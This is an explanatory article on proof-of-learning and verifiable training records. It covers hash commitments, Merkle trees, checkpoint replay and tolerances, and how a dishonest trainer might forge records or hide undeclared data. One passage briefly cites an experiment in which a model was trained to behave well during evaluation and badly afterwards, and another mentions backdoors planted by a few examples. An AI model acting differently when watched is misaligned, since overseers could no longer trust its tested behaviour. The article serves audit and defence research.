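# Proof-of-learning and verifiable training records: can an auditor confirm that a model's weights came from the declared data?

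## What the auditor is asked to believe

Proof-of-learning is a family of methods for checking how a machine-learning model was trained. The trainer keeps a log of the training run and gives it to an auditor, who does not trust the trainer and uses the log to test whether the training happened as described. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. Researchers have since tried to use it for a harder task, which is to let others confirm a developer's claim that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, came from running a stated procedure on stated data.

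Even if a developer publishes everything, an auditor may not be able to reproduce the weights exactly. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that computers round their sums and different machines add numbers in different orders, so an honest rerun on other hardware produces slightly different weights. Rerunning the training would also be prohibitively expensive. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note that a government auditing this way would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined.

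### Training as a chain of updates

Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step the computer takes a batch of examples from the data and measures the loss, a number for how wrong the model's predictions are. It then works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Every weight moves a little way in the opposite direction:

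Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · gₜ

Wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, gₜ for the gradient on the current batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A model's final weights can depend on the order of its training examples, which makes the auditor's job harder. For example, a model with a single weight w predicts y as w times x. Its loss is the squared error, w starts at 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. Example A has x = 1 and y = 5, so the gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) × 1 = −6 and w rises to 2.6. Example B has x = 2 and y = 4, so the gradient at w = 2.6 is 4.8 and w falls to 2.12. If B comes first, it leaves w at 2, because the model already predicts B correctly, and A then raises w to 2.6.

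In the toy example, an auditor who sees only the final weight of 2.6 cannot tell which data produced it. Training on A alone gives 2.6, and so does training on B and then A. A single step on x = 3 and y = 7, an example in neither history, also gives 2.6 because its gradient at w = 2 is also −6. With billions of weights, such coincidences do not arise by accident, but a trainer may look for them deliberately. Choi and colleagues describe attacks that construct a batch of data to push the weights in whatever direction the attacker wants.

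Real training carries more baggage from step to step. Most large runs use an optimizer, such as AdamW, that keeps running averages of past gradients, so the next step depends on this optimizer state as well as on the weights. A random seed, a starting number for the computer's pseudo-random choices, fixes such things as the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, insist that it include the optimizer state and everything else the next step needs, because otherwise an auditor cannot repeat that step. In the main experiment of Choi and colleagues, a model with 124 million weights trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (word fragments), with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. That makes 18 segments, a segment being the stretch between two consecutive checkpoints.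 For the largest models a single checkpoint may take up terabytes, according to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

### Hashes and commitments

Since the trainer holds all these files, the auditor needs some assurance that they have not changed since the run. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Under the common function SHA-256, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. So if a trainer publishes the hash of a dataset in March, which is called a commitment, and hands over the dataset in September, the auditor can recompute the hash and see whether it matches.

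Hashing alone doesn't hide short contents. A learning rate, for example, has perhaps a few dozen plausible values, and a rival could hash them all and compare the results with the trainer's hash. The trainer therefore adds a long random number, called a salt, before hashing and reveals it only at the audit. Xia and colleagues use a fresh 256-bit salt for every training step.

A commitment shows that the trainer has not edited a file since publishing its hash, but not that the file was true when it was hashed. A trainer can commit to a file that says "w = 2.6" without doing any arithmetic.

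### Four claims in one

"These weights came from this data" contains four separate claims:

1. The trainer really computed the recorded steps.
2. The data named in the record is the data that went into those steps.
3. Nothing else changed the weights.
4. The weights the auditor examined are the weights now in use.

If a trainer invents checkpoints, or skips every tenth update to save money, the claim about computation is false. The claim about data can be false even if every calculation is correct. In the toy model, a trainer who used x = 1, y = 5 can declare x = 3, y = 7, and an auditor who repeats the declared step will still get exactly 2.6.

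The claim that nothing else changed the weights is the hardest to confirm, because it is a negative. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, describes a developer who trains first on a privately scraped dataset and only then on the trust's data. Every recorded step is genuine and the declared data was used, but the record omits the training before the first checkpoint. Unrecorded training could also take place between two checkpoints or after the last one, and an auditor could confirm a thousand recorded steps without detecting it. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that takes much less computation than full retraining is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. A few examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input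 contains a particular trigger.

The last claim is that the model in production is the one the auditor certified. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a provider who has an auditor certify one model and then deploys another. An auditor who can open the production file can detect the swap by comparing its hash with the certified model's, but a customer who uses the model over the internet sees only its answers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) therefore treats proof that an output came from a committed model as a separate task from proof of training, with its own systems. Cruder methods try to detect changed weights from the model's answers alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls these methods promising but says their limits need to be much better understood.

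### Who might cheat

The original worry was that a thief would obtain a copy of a finished model and claim to have trained it, leaving a court or arbitrator to decide who did. Jia and colleagues assume the thief has the weights, the architecture and the full training dataset, but not the random choices made during the run, such as the seed and the order of the batches.

Their other cheat is a worker who is paid to do part of the training and returns wrong results. Xia and colleagues study a modern version, a contractor who fine-tunes a language model for a client (trains an existing model further on the client's data). The contractor might skip steps, shrink the batches, substitute a cheaper base model or fabricate the log. The client receives a working model and a plausible loss curve, but neither shows that the contractor did the agreed work.

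Developers who hide data have different motives. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), Liu and Sharma worry about researchers who train a model on the questions later used to test it. Shavit considers higher-stakes cases, in which companies break a regulator's rules on training or states break a treaty with a rival. Aguirre and Millet note that, even without malice, competitive pressure gives developers reasons to under-report how much training and how many unplanned changes went into a model.

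Finally, the developer may be sincere but mistaken because somebody else altered the run. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024, saying the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training. Rogelberg reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) that the company called rumours about the scale of the damage seriously exaggerated and said its large models were unaffected. ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, alleging code tampering in June and July, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Outsiders can also do harm through poisoned datasets and checkpoints, which Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues describe in *Trained to betray* (2026).

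An audit can help an honest developer detect tampering. If an intruder changed the weights between two logged steps, the log contains a step that nobody can reproduce. But if the intruder added documents to the dataset before the developer committed to it, all four claims are true even though the model is compromised. Xia and colleagues exclude that case from their audit. Proof of origin identifies which data to inspect, but someone still has to inspect it.

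### What the cheat can afford

Jia and colleagues require that forging a record take, on average, at least as much computation as training the model. They call a forgery "dishonest" only if it takes less, so someone who repeats the whole training to produce a record has made what they call an honest spoof. This definition suits ownership disputes, since a thief who must do as much computation as the original training has saved none by stealing the model. The scheme did not meet even this modest requirement, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts, because other researchers soon found ways to make false proofs with little computation.

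The 2021 standard is poorly suited to a developer with something to hide. Suppose that a training run costs $100 million and a convincing forged record costs $120 million. The scheme meets the standard because forgery costs more than training, and a thief would give up and train a model from scratch. But a developer who used forbidden data has already paid for the training run and may be willing to spend another $120 million to keep the model. Shavit suggests that a rule-breaker might pay double the cost of training to escape detection. Shavit also notes that the developer, unlike the thief, has the true record to work from, including the random choices made during training.

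Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which has to withstand every computationally feasible cheat. The first requirement, uniqueness, is that the trainer must be unable to find a second dataset that would honestly lead to the same weights, even given a very long time. The one-weight model above fails this badly. The second, faithfulness, is that the auditor must be able to detect fake checkpoints that the declared data could not have produced. Any method that met this standard would also settle ownership disputes, but a method that settles ownership disputes may not meet it. Choi and colleagues did not claim to have met the standard, and they describe their own tests as heuristics and an opening proposal.

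The auditor has some advantages. Choi and colleagues assume a trainer who lies only when confident of not being caught, and Shavit notes that the trainer must finalize the record before knowing which tests the auditor will run. The auditor can also keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear inspections. This uncertainty ought to worry a company with a reputation to lose, but it is less likely to deter a government that expects a decisive gain from one undetected run.

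### Soundness

A scheme is sound if it accepts a false claim only with a small, stated probability, and complete if an honest trainer passes. Choi and colleagues require both in their definition, with one small error rate for rejecting true records and another for accepting forged ones.

The stated probability matters because spot checks can miss false steps. Suppose a run has 200 steps and the auditor repeats ten of them, chosen at random after the trainer has committed to the record. Xia and colleagues calculate that if ten of the 200 steps are false, the auditor has a 41 per cent chance of catching the trainer. If only one is false, the chance is 5 per cent, and the auditor would have to repeat 180 steps to raise it to 90 per cent by random choice alone. Even one false step can be serious, because a trainer could replace the entire model between two recorded states, although a jump of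 that size would stand out in the record.

A soundness guarantee therefore has to specify how much of a record must be false for it to apply. Liu and Sharma bound the probability that an auditor accepts a record with at least k invalid updates, and the bound depends on k and on the protocol's settings. Their guarantee also rests on assumptions, including, in the practical version, that the trainer cannot forge or modify a sealed program that runs alongside the training and helps produce the record.

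### Why testing the model's behaviour is not enough

A trainer can prepare a model for an examination, which is one problem with examining only the finished model, though doing so would be far simpler than checking the training run. Aguirre and Millet cite an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to behave well during evaluation and badly afterwards.

Even without such tricks, a model's behaviour is poor evidence of what data it was trained on. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data by checking whether the model predicts that text unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the proper comparison is with the same model trained without the text. For a large commercial model, nobody outside the company that trained it can produce that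 comparison. Without it, they argue, no one can put a limit on the test's false positive rate.

They allow three exceptions: random markers planted in the data beforehand, watermarked data, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. A publisher might add a random nine-digit number to an article. If a model then ranks that number as more likely than every other possible one, the odds of coincidence are one in a billion, which is strong evidence that the article was in the training data. An auditor looking for secret alteration cannot rely on such markers, because nobody has declared or marked the data in question.

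The best behavioural evidence of origin comes from Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Language models memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Anyone who knows the order of the data in a training run can therefore test whether a suspect model's predictions correlate with that order. If the trainer shuffled the data and the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation is due to chance, and its probability can be calculated exactly. The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of openly documented models with 1 to 12 billion weights. For all but six, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was on the order of one in 100 million or less.

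So a model's behaviour can establish that it descends from a particular run. But the test recognised nearly all of those descendants even though every one had been trained further after that run. An auditor would therefore expect a positive result both from an untouched model and from one that somebody had secretly trained further.

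## Recording the run and fixing the data in advance

An auditor can learn little from a finished model, so the evidence has to come from the training run, and only the trainer can collect it. Each update overwrites the previous weights, and a later rerun will not reproduce them exactly. The trainer therefore has to decide before the run what to save, and has to publish some of it before the first step.

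### The four-part record

The record that Jia and colleagues designed consists of four lists:

1. Checkpoints: the weights, saved every k steps.
2. Data indices: for each step, the positions in the dataset of the examples in that batch.
3. Data signatures: for each step, a hash of those examples.
4. Settings: the learning rate, optimizer, loss function and architecture.

For the one-weight model, trained on example A and then on B with a checkpoint at every step, the record would look like this:

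| Step | Weight before the step | Examples | Signature | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | A | hash of (1, 5) | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.6 | B | hash of (2, 4) | 0.1 |
| End | 2.12 | | | |

The signatures matter when the trainer wants to keep the data private and show the auditor only the batches being checked. Without them, a trainer could submit invented checkpoints, wait for the auditor's request and then make up examples that lead from one checkpoint to the next.

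The record must also start from legitimate weights. Otherwise a thief could start it at a stolen model's final weights and claim they were drawn at random. Jia and colleagues accept either random weights drawn by a well-known method or an existing model that has its own record. To check random weights, they test whether each layer's weights have the distribution that the method should produce. In their experiments with two image classifiers, the smaller network failed this test after seven training steps on average and the larger after one. But the test covers only the overall distribution, and Choi and colleagues warn that it is loose enough for a cheat to pick a convenient starting point that still passes.

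The checkpoints used by Jia and colleagues hold only the weights, and later designs save more. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, add the optimizer state and the state of any random changes to the training images. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), a presentation from the storage-industry association SNIA, also lists the random-number generator's state. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, the trainer must also record the numerical precision and the order in which the chips added their numbers for the replay to be exact.

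The record should also include the training code. That code could contain a few megabytes of undeclared text and train the model on it, and a hash of the dataset would not reveal this. Liu and Sharma therefore cap the length of the training program, so that in practice whatever the model learns has to come from the declared data.

### How often to save a checkpoint

A run of T steps with a checkpoint every k steps produces about T/k checkpoints, and replaying the segment between two consecutive checkpoints takes k steps. Saving fewer checkpoints reduces storage but increases the computation needed for each check.

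Jia and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 200 passes through the data (epochs) of 390 steps each, or 78,000 steps in all. If the trainer saves only one checkpoint per epoch, 200 in total, an auditor who replays one segment from each epoch has to repeat the whole training. Saving a checkpoint every 39 steps means storing 2,000 of them, but the auditor can then replay one segment per epoch by repeating only a tenth of the training.

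Rounding differences also build up more over long segments, so the auditor has to accept a looser match. Jia and colleagues still found one checkpoint per epoch workable for their small networks. They count this as no extra storage because many developers already save that often. Choi and colleagues need at least two checkpoints per epoch because their test of the data order identifies only which segment an example fell into. If an epoch were a single segment, the test couldn't distinguish one order of its examples from another.

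### Storage for a 405-billion-parameter model

A snapshot of 405 billion weights takes up about 810 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer keep 100 such snapshots, or 81 TB, which they call modest compared with the storage such clusters already have. However, these snapshots come from consecutive steps, and each new one replaces the oldest. For an audit of the whole run, the trainer must either keep every snapshot or keep permanent checkpoints from which to replay the steps in between.

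These snapshots also leave out the optimizer state, so an auditor can use them to run the model forwards on a batch but not to repeat the update that followed. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, puts a full checkpoint for a model of this size at 5.29 TB, six and a half times the weights alone, so a hundred of them take up 529 TB.

MLCommons also describes the training of Meta's Llama 3 models, which ran for 54 days on 16,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips). It estimates that a cluster of that size should save a checkpoint about every 9.3 minutes, so that a crash destroys little work. A trainer who only fears crashes can delete each checkpoint once a newer one is safe, but a trainer who expects an audit has to keep them. For a 405-billion-parameter model on such a cluster, the sums come out as follows:

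| Interval | Checkpoints in 54 days | Storage, with optimizer state | Accelerator-hours to replay one segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.3 minutes | about 8,400 | 44,000 TB | 2,480 |
| 1 hour | 1,296 | 6,900 TB | 16,000 |
| 1 day | 54 | 286 TB | 384,000 |

A daily checkpoint is cheap to store, but the auditor would need 16,000 accelerators for a day to replay a single segment.

### Merkle trees

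The trainer could hash the whole dataset as one file, but then the auditor would need all of it to check a single document. A Merkle tree avoids this. For a dataset of four documents, the trainer builds one in three steps:

1. Hash each document, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. Join h₁ to h₂ and hash the pair, which gives h₁₂. Do the same with h₃ and h₄ to get h₃₄.
3. Join h₁₂ to h₃₄ and hash the pair. The result is the root, and the trainer publishes it.

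A change to the third document changes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root. To prove that the third document was in the dataset, the trainer gives the auditor that document, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one, without seeing the other three documents. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the number of documents. For a billion documents it is 30, which together take up less than a kilobyte.

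*Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) describes a standard precaution. Before hashing, the program puts the label "leaf:" in front of a document and "node:" in front of a joined pair of hashes. Without the labels, someone could pass off h₁ joined to h₂ as a document, because its hash is in the tree.

The same method works for a checkpoint. Ali and Cassioli give each tensor (a named block of weights) its own leaf, so an auditor with an authentic copy can identify any altered block.

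The trainer still has to keep the checkpoint itself. If the auditor's replay gives 2.1200001 where the record has 2.12, the two hashes will be completely different, and the auditor cannot tell a rounding difference from a forgery. For this reason, Jia and colleagues decided against hashing weights to save space. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), a scheme for blockchains (public ledgers that no single party controls), has the trainer publish only a hash of each checkpoint but produce the weights on request. The auditor can then check the file against its hash and compare the weights with the replay within a tolerance.

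### Hash chains

A Merkle tree suits a dataset that is complete before training. For a log that grows during the run, the trainer can use a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each entry covers the change in the weights, the learning rate, the batch and the step number. If somebody edits the third entry, h₃ and every hash after it change.

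A trainer who has the whole hash-chained log can edit any entry and recompute all the later hashes in moments. The chain protects only the entries up to a hash that somebody else already holds, so the trainer has to publish the latest hash at intervals during the run.

Each segment must also end with the weights that the next one starts from, and the last must end with the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol as described doesn't require this, so a trainer could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. They propose adding this check, which needs only the hashes.

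### What early publication prevents

A trainer who publishes the dataset's root before training has to choose the data without knowing what the weights will be. If the root is published after training but before the audit, the trainer can no longer change the data in response to the auditor's questions. But the trainer already knows every checkpoint by then, and may have built a false dataset whose batches lead from each checkpoint to the next.

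Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the trainer publish one hash before the first training step. It covers a description of the model and training procedure, and the roots of the dataset and the starting weights. The description stays private.

The publication date proves that the dataset existed by then, but it doesn't prove that training started afterwards. A trainer could train secretly in January, build a matching dataset in February, publish its root in March and claim to have trained in April. Preventing this requires the run to depend on something nobody could have known in January. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* takes the random seed from a hash of the previous block on the blockchain together with the trainer's identity, so nobody could have used that seed before the block existed.

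*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, such as a blockchain or the public logs of website certificates, so that nobody can revise it later. Ali and Cassioli point out that anyone can register any root on an open blockchain. The auditor therefore has to learn through another channel which account belongs to the trainer. A trainer could also register roots for ten datasets and later reveal only the most convenient one, so the auditor should ask about all of them. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the ledger keeps every training plan the trainer posted, along with the verdict on each.

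Publishing roots during the run can also reduce storage. In the same design, the trainer publishes a root over each epoch's checkpoints, and a random draw then selects the segments for the auditor to check. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in tests on networks of up to 500,000 weights. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the total number of draws is fixed, the trainer knows after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest giving every segment the same independent chance of selection.

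Their networks trained for 25 epochs, but the language model of Choi and colleagues did not complete one. Publishing a root once per epoch would save nothing in a run like that, so the trainer would have to publish one after each shorter stretch of training.

### A seed made from the data

Choi and colleagues tie the run to the dataset more tightly, by making the data determine how training begins. The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number r of the trainer's own choice and hashes the result:

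s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the examples and s is the seed. One public program turns s into the starting weights and another turns it into the order of the data. The auditor can recompute s from only the hashes of the examples and r, and then check whether the first checkpoint and the data order match it.

If the trainer changes one bit of one example, that example's hash changes and so does s. The two programs then produce starting weights and an order unrelated to the originals. Without the seed rule, the trainer of the one-weight model could declare x = 3, y = 7 in place of example A. Under the rule, that false dataset might require starting at −0.7 and training on B first, which would not match the recorded weights of 2, 2.6 and 2.12. Adjusting the false example would only produce another starting weight and order.

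Choi and colleagues argue informally that, for ordinary neural networks, it is hopeless for a trainer to search for a seed whose starting weights lead to the desired model. Swapping units within a layer, along with their connections, does not change the model's output. Ten units can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, and 100 units in about 10¹⁵⁸. Training favors none of these arrangements, so a random start is equally likely to end at any of them. If the arrangements lie far apart, the chance of ending near one particular set of weights is tiny.

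Choi and colleagues do not prove that this condition holds, and they note linear models as an exception. In a linear model, such as the one-weight model, almost any starting point leads to nearly the same result after enough training.

The number r lets an honest trainer run several experiments on the same data, but it also gives a dishonest one about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. Twelve examples have 479 million possible orders, so the trainer could find a seed for almost any of them. With 20 examples there are over two billion billion orders, and a search for a particular one would almost certainly fail.

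A trainer could still try seeds until one achieves a more modest aim. In a run of 18 equal segments, about one seed in 612 million puts seven chosen documents all in the last segment. Trying each seed takes some hashing and shuffling but no training, and the trainer might benefit from the late placement because language models retain text from late in training slightly better.

The trainer can also get more than 4.3 billion seeds, because adding a space to one document produces a fresh set. Publishing the root before training doesn't prevent this, because the trainer can search before publishing. A sounder rule would have the trainer commit to both the dataset and r, then mix into the seed a public random value that appears only after the commitment.

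The seed also requires the data to exist in advance. When data arrives in stages, the trainer can make a new seed for each stage, provided each stage is large enough to stop the trainer from searching for a particular order. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during training, so that data can't be hashed beforehand. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning is increasingly important to what frontier models can do, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

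### What an intact log leaves unproved

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training ledger for a market where companies buy and sell training data. The trainer first commits to a list of documents and to the starting weights. After each step or at chosen checkpoints, the trainer logs the batch, the model's test results and a commitment to the new weights. A hash chain links the entries.

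The auditor then makes four checks:

1. The document list gives the committed root.
2. The chain of hashes recomputes correctly.
3. The first and last commitments match the expected starting weights and the finished model.
4. The reported results agree with the log.

A false log can pass all four checks. Suppose the trainer of the one-weight model logs a start at 2, then 2.6 after example A and 2.5 after example B, and submits a model with a weight of 2.5. The list, the chain and both end points pass, and the trainer can report the 2.5 model's true test results. Xu and colleagues state that their checks establish the integrity of the record but do not verify that the trainer computed anything correctly.

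Another weakness of their ledger is that it builds the dataset's root from document IDs. Unless each ID is derived from the document's text, a trainer can replace a document but keep its ID, which leaves the root unchanged. *Poisoned Acoustics* avoids this by hashing each sample's files and label along with its ID.

Better hashing would not expose the false weight of 2.5. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that when the trainer produces every commitment, the commitments can all be consistent with each other and still describe a computation that never happened. To catch the false weight in the one-weight model, the auditor has to redo the arithmetic, which shows that a step on B from 2.6 leads to 2.12.

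## Replaying parts of the run

An auditor replays a segment by loading its first checkpoint, repeating the recorded steps on the recorded data, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. The two usually differ a little even when the trainer is honest, so the auditor must decide how large a difference to accept.

### The checking procedure

Jia and colleagues have the auditor work in this order:

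1. Test the starting weights, or check the record of the existing model that training began from.
2. Measure how far the weights moved in each segment, and choose the segments with the largest moves in each epoch.
3. Obtain the data for those segments and check it against the hashes in the record.
4. Load the first checkpoint of each chosen segment and run its k steps with the recorded settings.
5. Measure the distance from the result to the next recorded checkpoint. If it exceeds the tolerance in any segment, reject the record.

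For random starting weights they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of a layer's weights below each value with the share that the declared random method would produce. The larger the widest gap, the less likely the weights came from that method. In their experiments a layer fails if a gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in 100 times, and one failed layer is enough to reject the record. The record of an honestly initialised network with 20 independent layers would then be rejected about 18 per cent of the time, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold for each layer.

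### Why an honest replay differs

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

A chip splits a sum of thousands of numbers among many small processors and then combines their partial results. In *OVIG*, a scheme for checking outsourced training, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) attribute mismatches between the original run and its replay partly to the order of these additions, the scheduling of work on the chip and the mixing of numerical precisions.

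A small difference in the weights also changes the next gradient, so differences build up. Jia and colleagues represent the effect as a random term zₜ in each update:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · gₜ + zₜ

They assume that this noise is independent from step to step and has the same distribution throughout the run. On that assumption, they prove that the uncertainty about the weights, measured as entropy, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The auditor therefore starts each segment from a recorded checkpoint, so errors don't carry over from one segment to the next.

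The effect of the noise is probably less uniform than that. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues found an early "chaotic" phase in which extremely small disturbances reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, but the effect faded rapidly as training went on. The learning rate matters too. In *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022), disturbing only the last binary digit of each update made the training of image classifiers diverge significantly, and a different learning rate removed the divergence.

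An auditor who uses one tolerance for the whole run has to set it for the noisiest stretch, which makes it too generous elsewhere. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the original scheme for this slack, which forgers can exploit.

### Setting the tolerance

The reproduction error is the distance between the recorded weights W and the replayed weights W′ at the end of a segment:

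ε(t) = d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ)

The distance d is usually Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. In the one-weight model, d is the gap between two numbers, so the false 2.5 has an error of 0.38 when the replay gives 2.12.

To judge whether an error is large, Jia and colleagues compare it with a reference distance. They train two models to completion with the same architecture and dataset but different random starting weights and batches, and measure how far apart the finished weights are. The tolerance δ must lie between the largest honest error and this reference distance:

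max ε(t) < δ < d_ref

The tolerance has to be high enough for the auditor to accept honest records, but not so high that the auditor might accept an unrelated model as a match. The range between these limits can be wide. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) sets the tolerance at about a hundredth of the reference distance.

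Fang and colleagues later measured this distance again for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Independently trained copies ended about 71.5 units apart, although each copy's weights were only about 55.5 units from zero. For the larger ResNet-50, the figures were 58.1 and 44.6. The ResNet-20 distances imply an angle of about 80 degrees between two independent weight vectors, close to the 90 degrees expected of unrelated directions. An independent training run therefore has practically no chance of ending at the recorded weights, even if the resulting model classifies images equally well.

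A limit of one hundredth of 71.5, or about 0.7, still leaves a trainer some room to alter the weights secretly. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, with a typical size of about 0.11. A change of 0.7 could shift every weight by 0.0014, which might be harmless, or shift a single weight by nearly seven times the typical size. An auditor can rule out the second by also limiting the largest change in any one weight. In the 2021 measurements, the largest single-weight difference between independent models was about 2.7, so one hundredth of that would give a limit of 0.027. This limit is not enough alone, because a trainer could move all 270,000 weights by 0.02 each and stay within it.

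The auditor also has to compare the tolerance with how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved only 0.5 units and the tolerance is 0.7, the auditor would accept the segment even if the replay left them unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divide the error by the distance the weights moved.

### The 2021 experiments

Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each batch held 128 images. They then replayed each run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order. The table gives the largest Euclidean error as a fraction of the reference distance:

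| Network | Replaying one step at a time | Replaying the whole run at once | Whole run with deterministic operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |

Replaying the whole ResNet-20 run at once produced weights almost as far from the original's as those of an independently trained model. So an auditor who retrained the model from scratch and compared the final weights would learn almost nothing. But the error from replaying a single step was well below a tolerance of 0.01.

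Deterministic operations are software settings that remove some of the randomness from the calculations. They reduced the ResNet-20 error by about two fifths but did not help with ResNet-50. They also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Saving a ResNet-20 checkpoint once per epoch and replaying each epoch separately gave a smaller error without affecting speed or accuracy. Later methods remove all the numerical noise but require some extra computation or storage.

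These errors come from records made on one machine and checked on another. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) report in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that errors about ten times smaller were possible only when the same machine made and checked the record. An auditor with different hardware therefore needs a looser tolerance. The researchers also insist that the auditor should choose the checkpoint interval, because a trainer could get a looser tolerance by choosing a long one.

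Storage was manageable for networks of this size. Jia and colleagues store each weight in two bytes instead of four, which halves the space and, they say, adds very little error. A ResNet-20 checkpoint then takes about half a megabyte. Saving a checkpoint every epoch takes about 108 MB for the whole run, while saving one every step takes 42 GB.

### Calibration for larger models

Measuring the reference distance requires training at least one more model to completion, which defeats the purpose of an audit meant to take less computation than retraining. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on small networks, replaying the chosen segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one training run, mostly because the auditor trained a reference model. The auditor replayed segments of that model's training run to set the tolerance,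 and also used the model to train a separate statistical test.

Su and colleagues set the audit's limit without a full reference run. They run the declared procedure briefly on several types of GPU (the chip most used for training) and base the limit on how much the gradients differ. Across ten GPUs and a range of language and image models, differences between honest runs were usually largest early in training, so a limit measured on a short early run also worked for later steps. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of checks on honest runs failed when the training settings stayed fixed. When the researchers reused a limit with other datasets or GPUs, the worst failure rate was 1.1 per cent.

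They compare gradients because some training operations, such as capping the size of an update, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also look at the distribution of differences across the weights, since a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. With Qwen3, a family of open language models from Alibaba, they could use segments of 2,000 steps, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold compared with keeping evidence for every step. The system added 14.3 per cent to the training computation, not counting the initial calibration.

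This is better evidence than the 2021 experiments provided that replay can work on different hardware, but Su and colleagues studied fine-tuning, where training starts from a finished model. Pretraining starts from random weights and includes a chaotic early phase, which may need shorter segments. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimizer state. A trainer could alter the running averages of past gradients instead of the weights, and later updates would carry the change into the model.

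### Checking only the largest updates

Replaying every segment takes as much compute as training the model again. Jia and colleagues therefore replay only the Q segments where the weights moved furthest in each epoch. They reason that honest updates tend to be small, because a large step can overshoot the point where the loss is lowest. If a forger skipped the training and reached a stolen model's weights in a large jump, that jump would be among the first segments the auditor checks.

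They tested this with a spliced record. The forger trains a new model from random weights for a while, which gives the record a genuine beginning, then trains the stolen model for one more epoch, which gives it a genuine end. Only the jump between the two is false. In both networks, the jump was about as large as the reference distance and far larger than any honest update, so replaying the largest update in each epoch would expose it. That requires replaying 200 of the 78,000 steps. An auditor who chose 200 steps at random would have a one in 390 chance of finding the jump.

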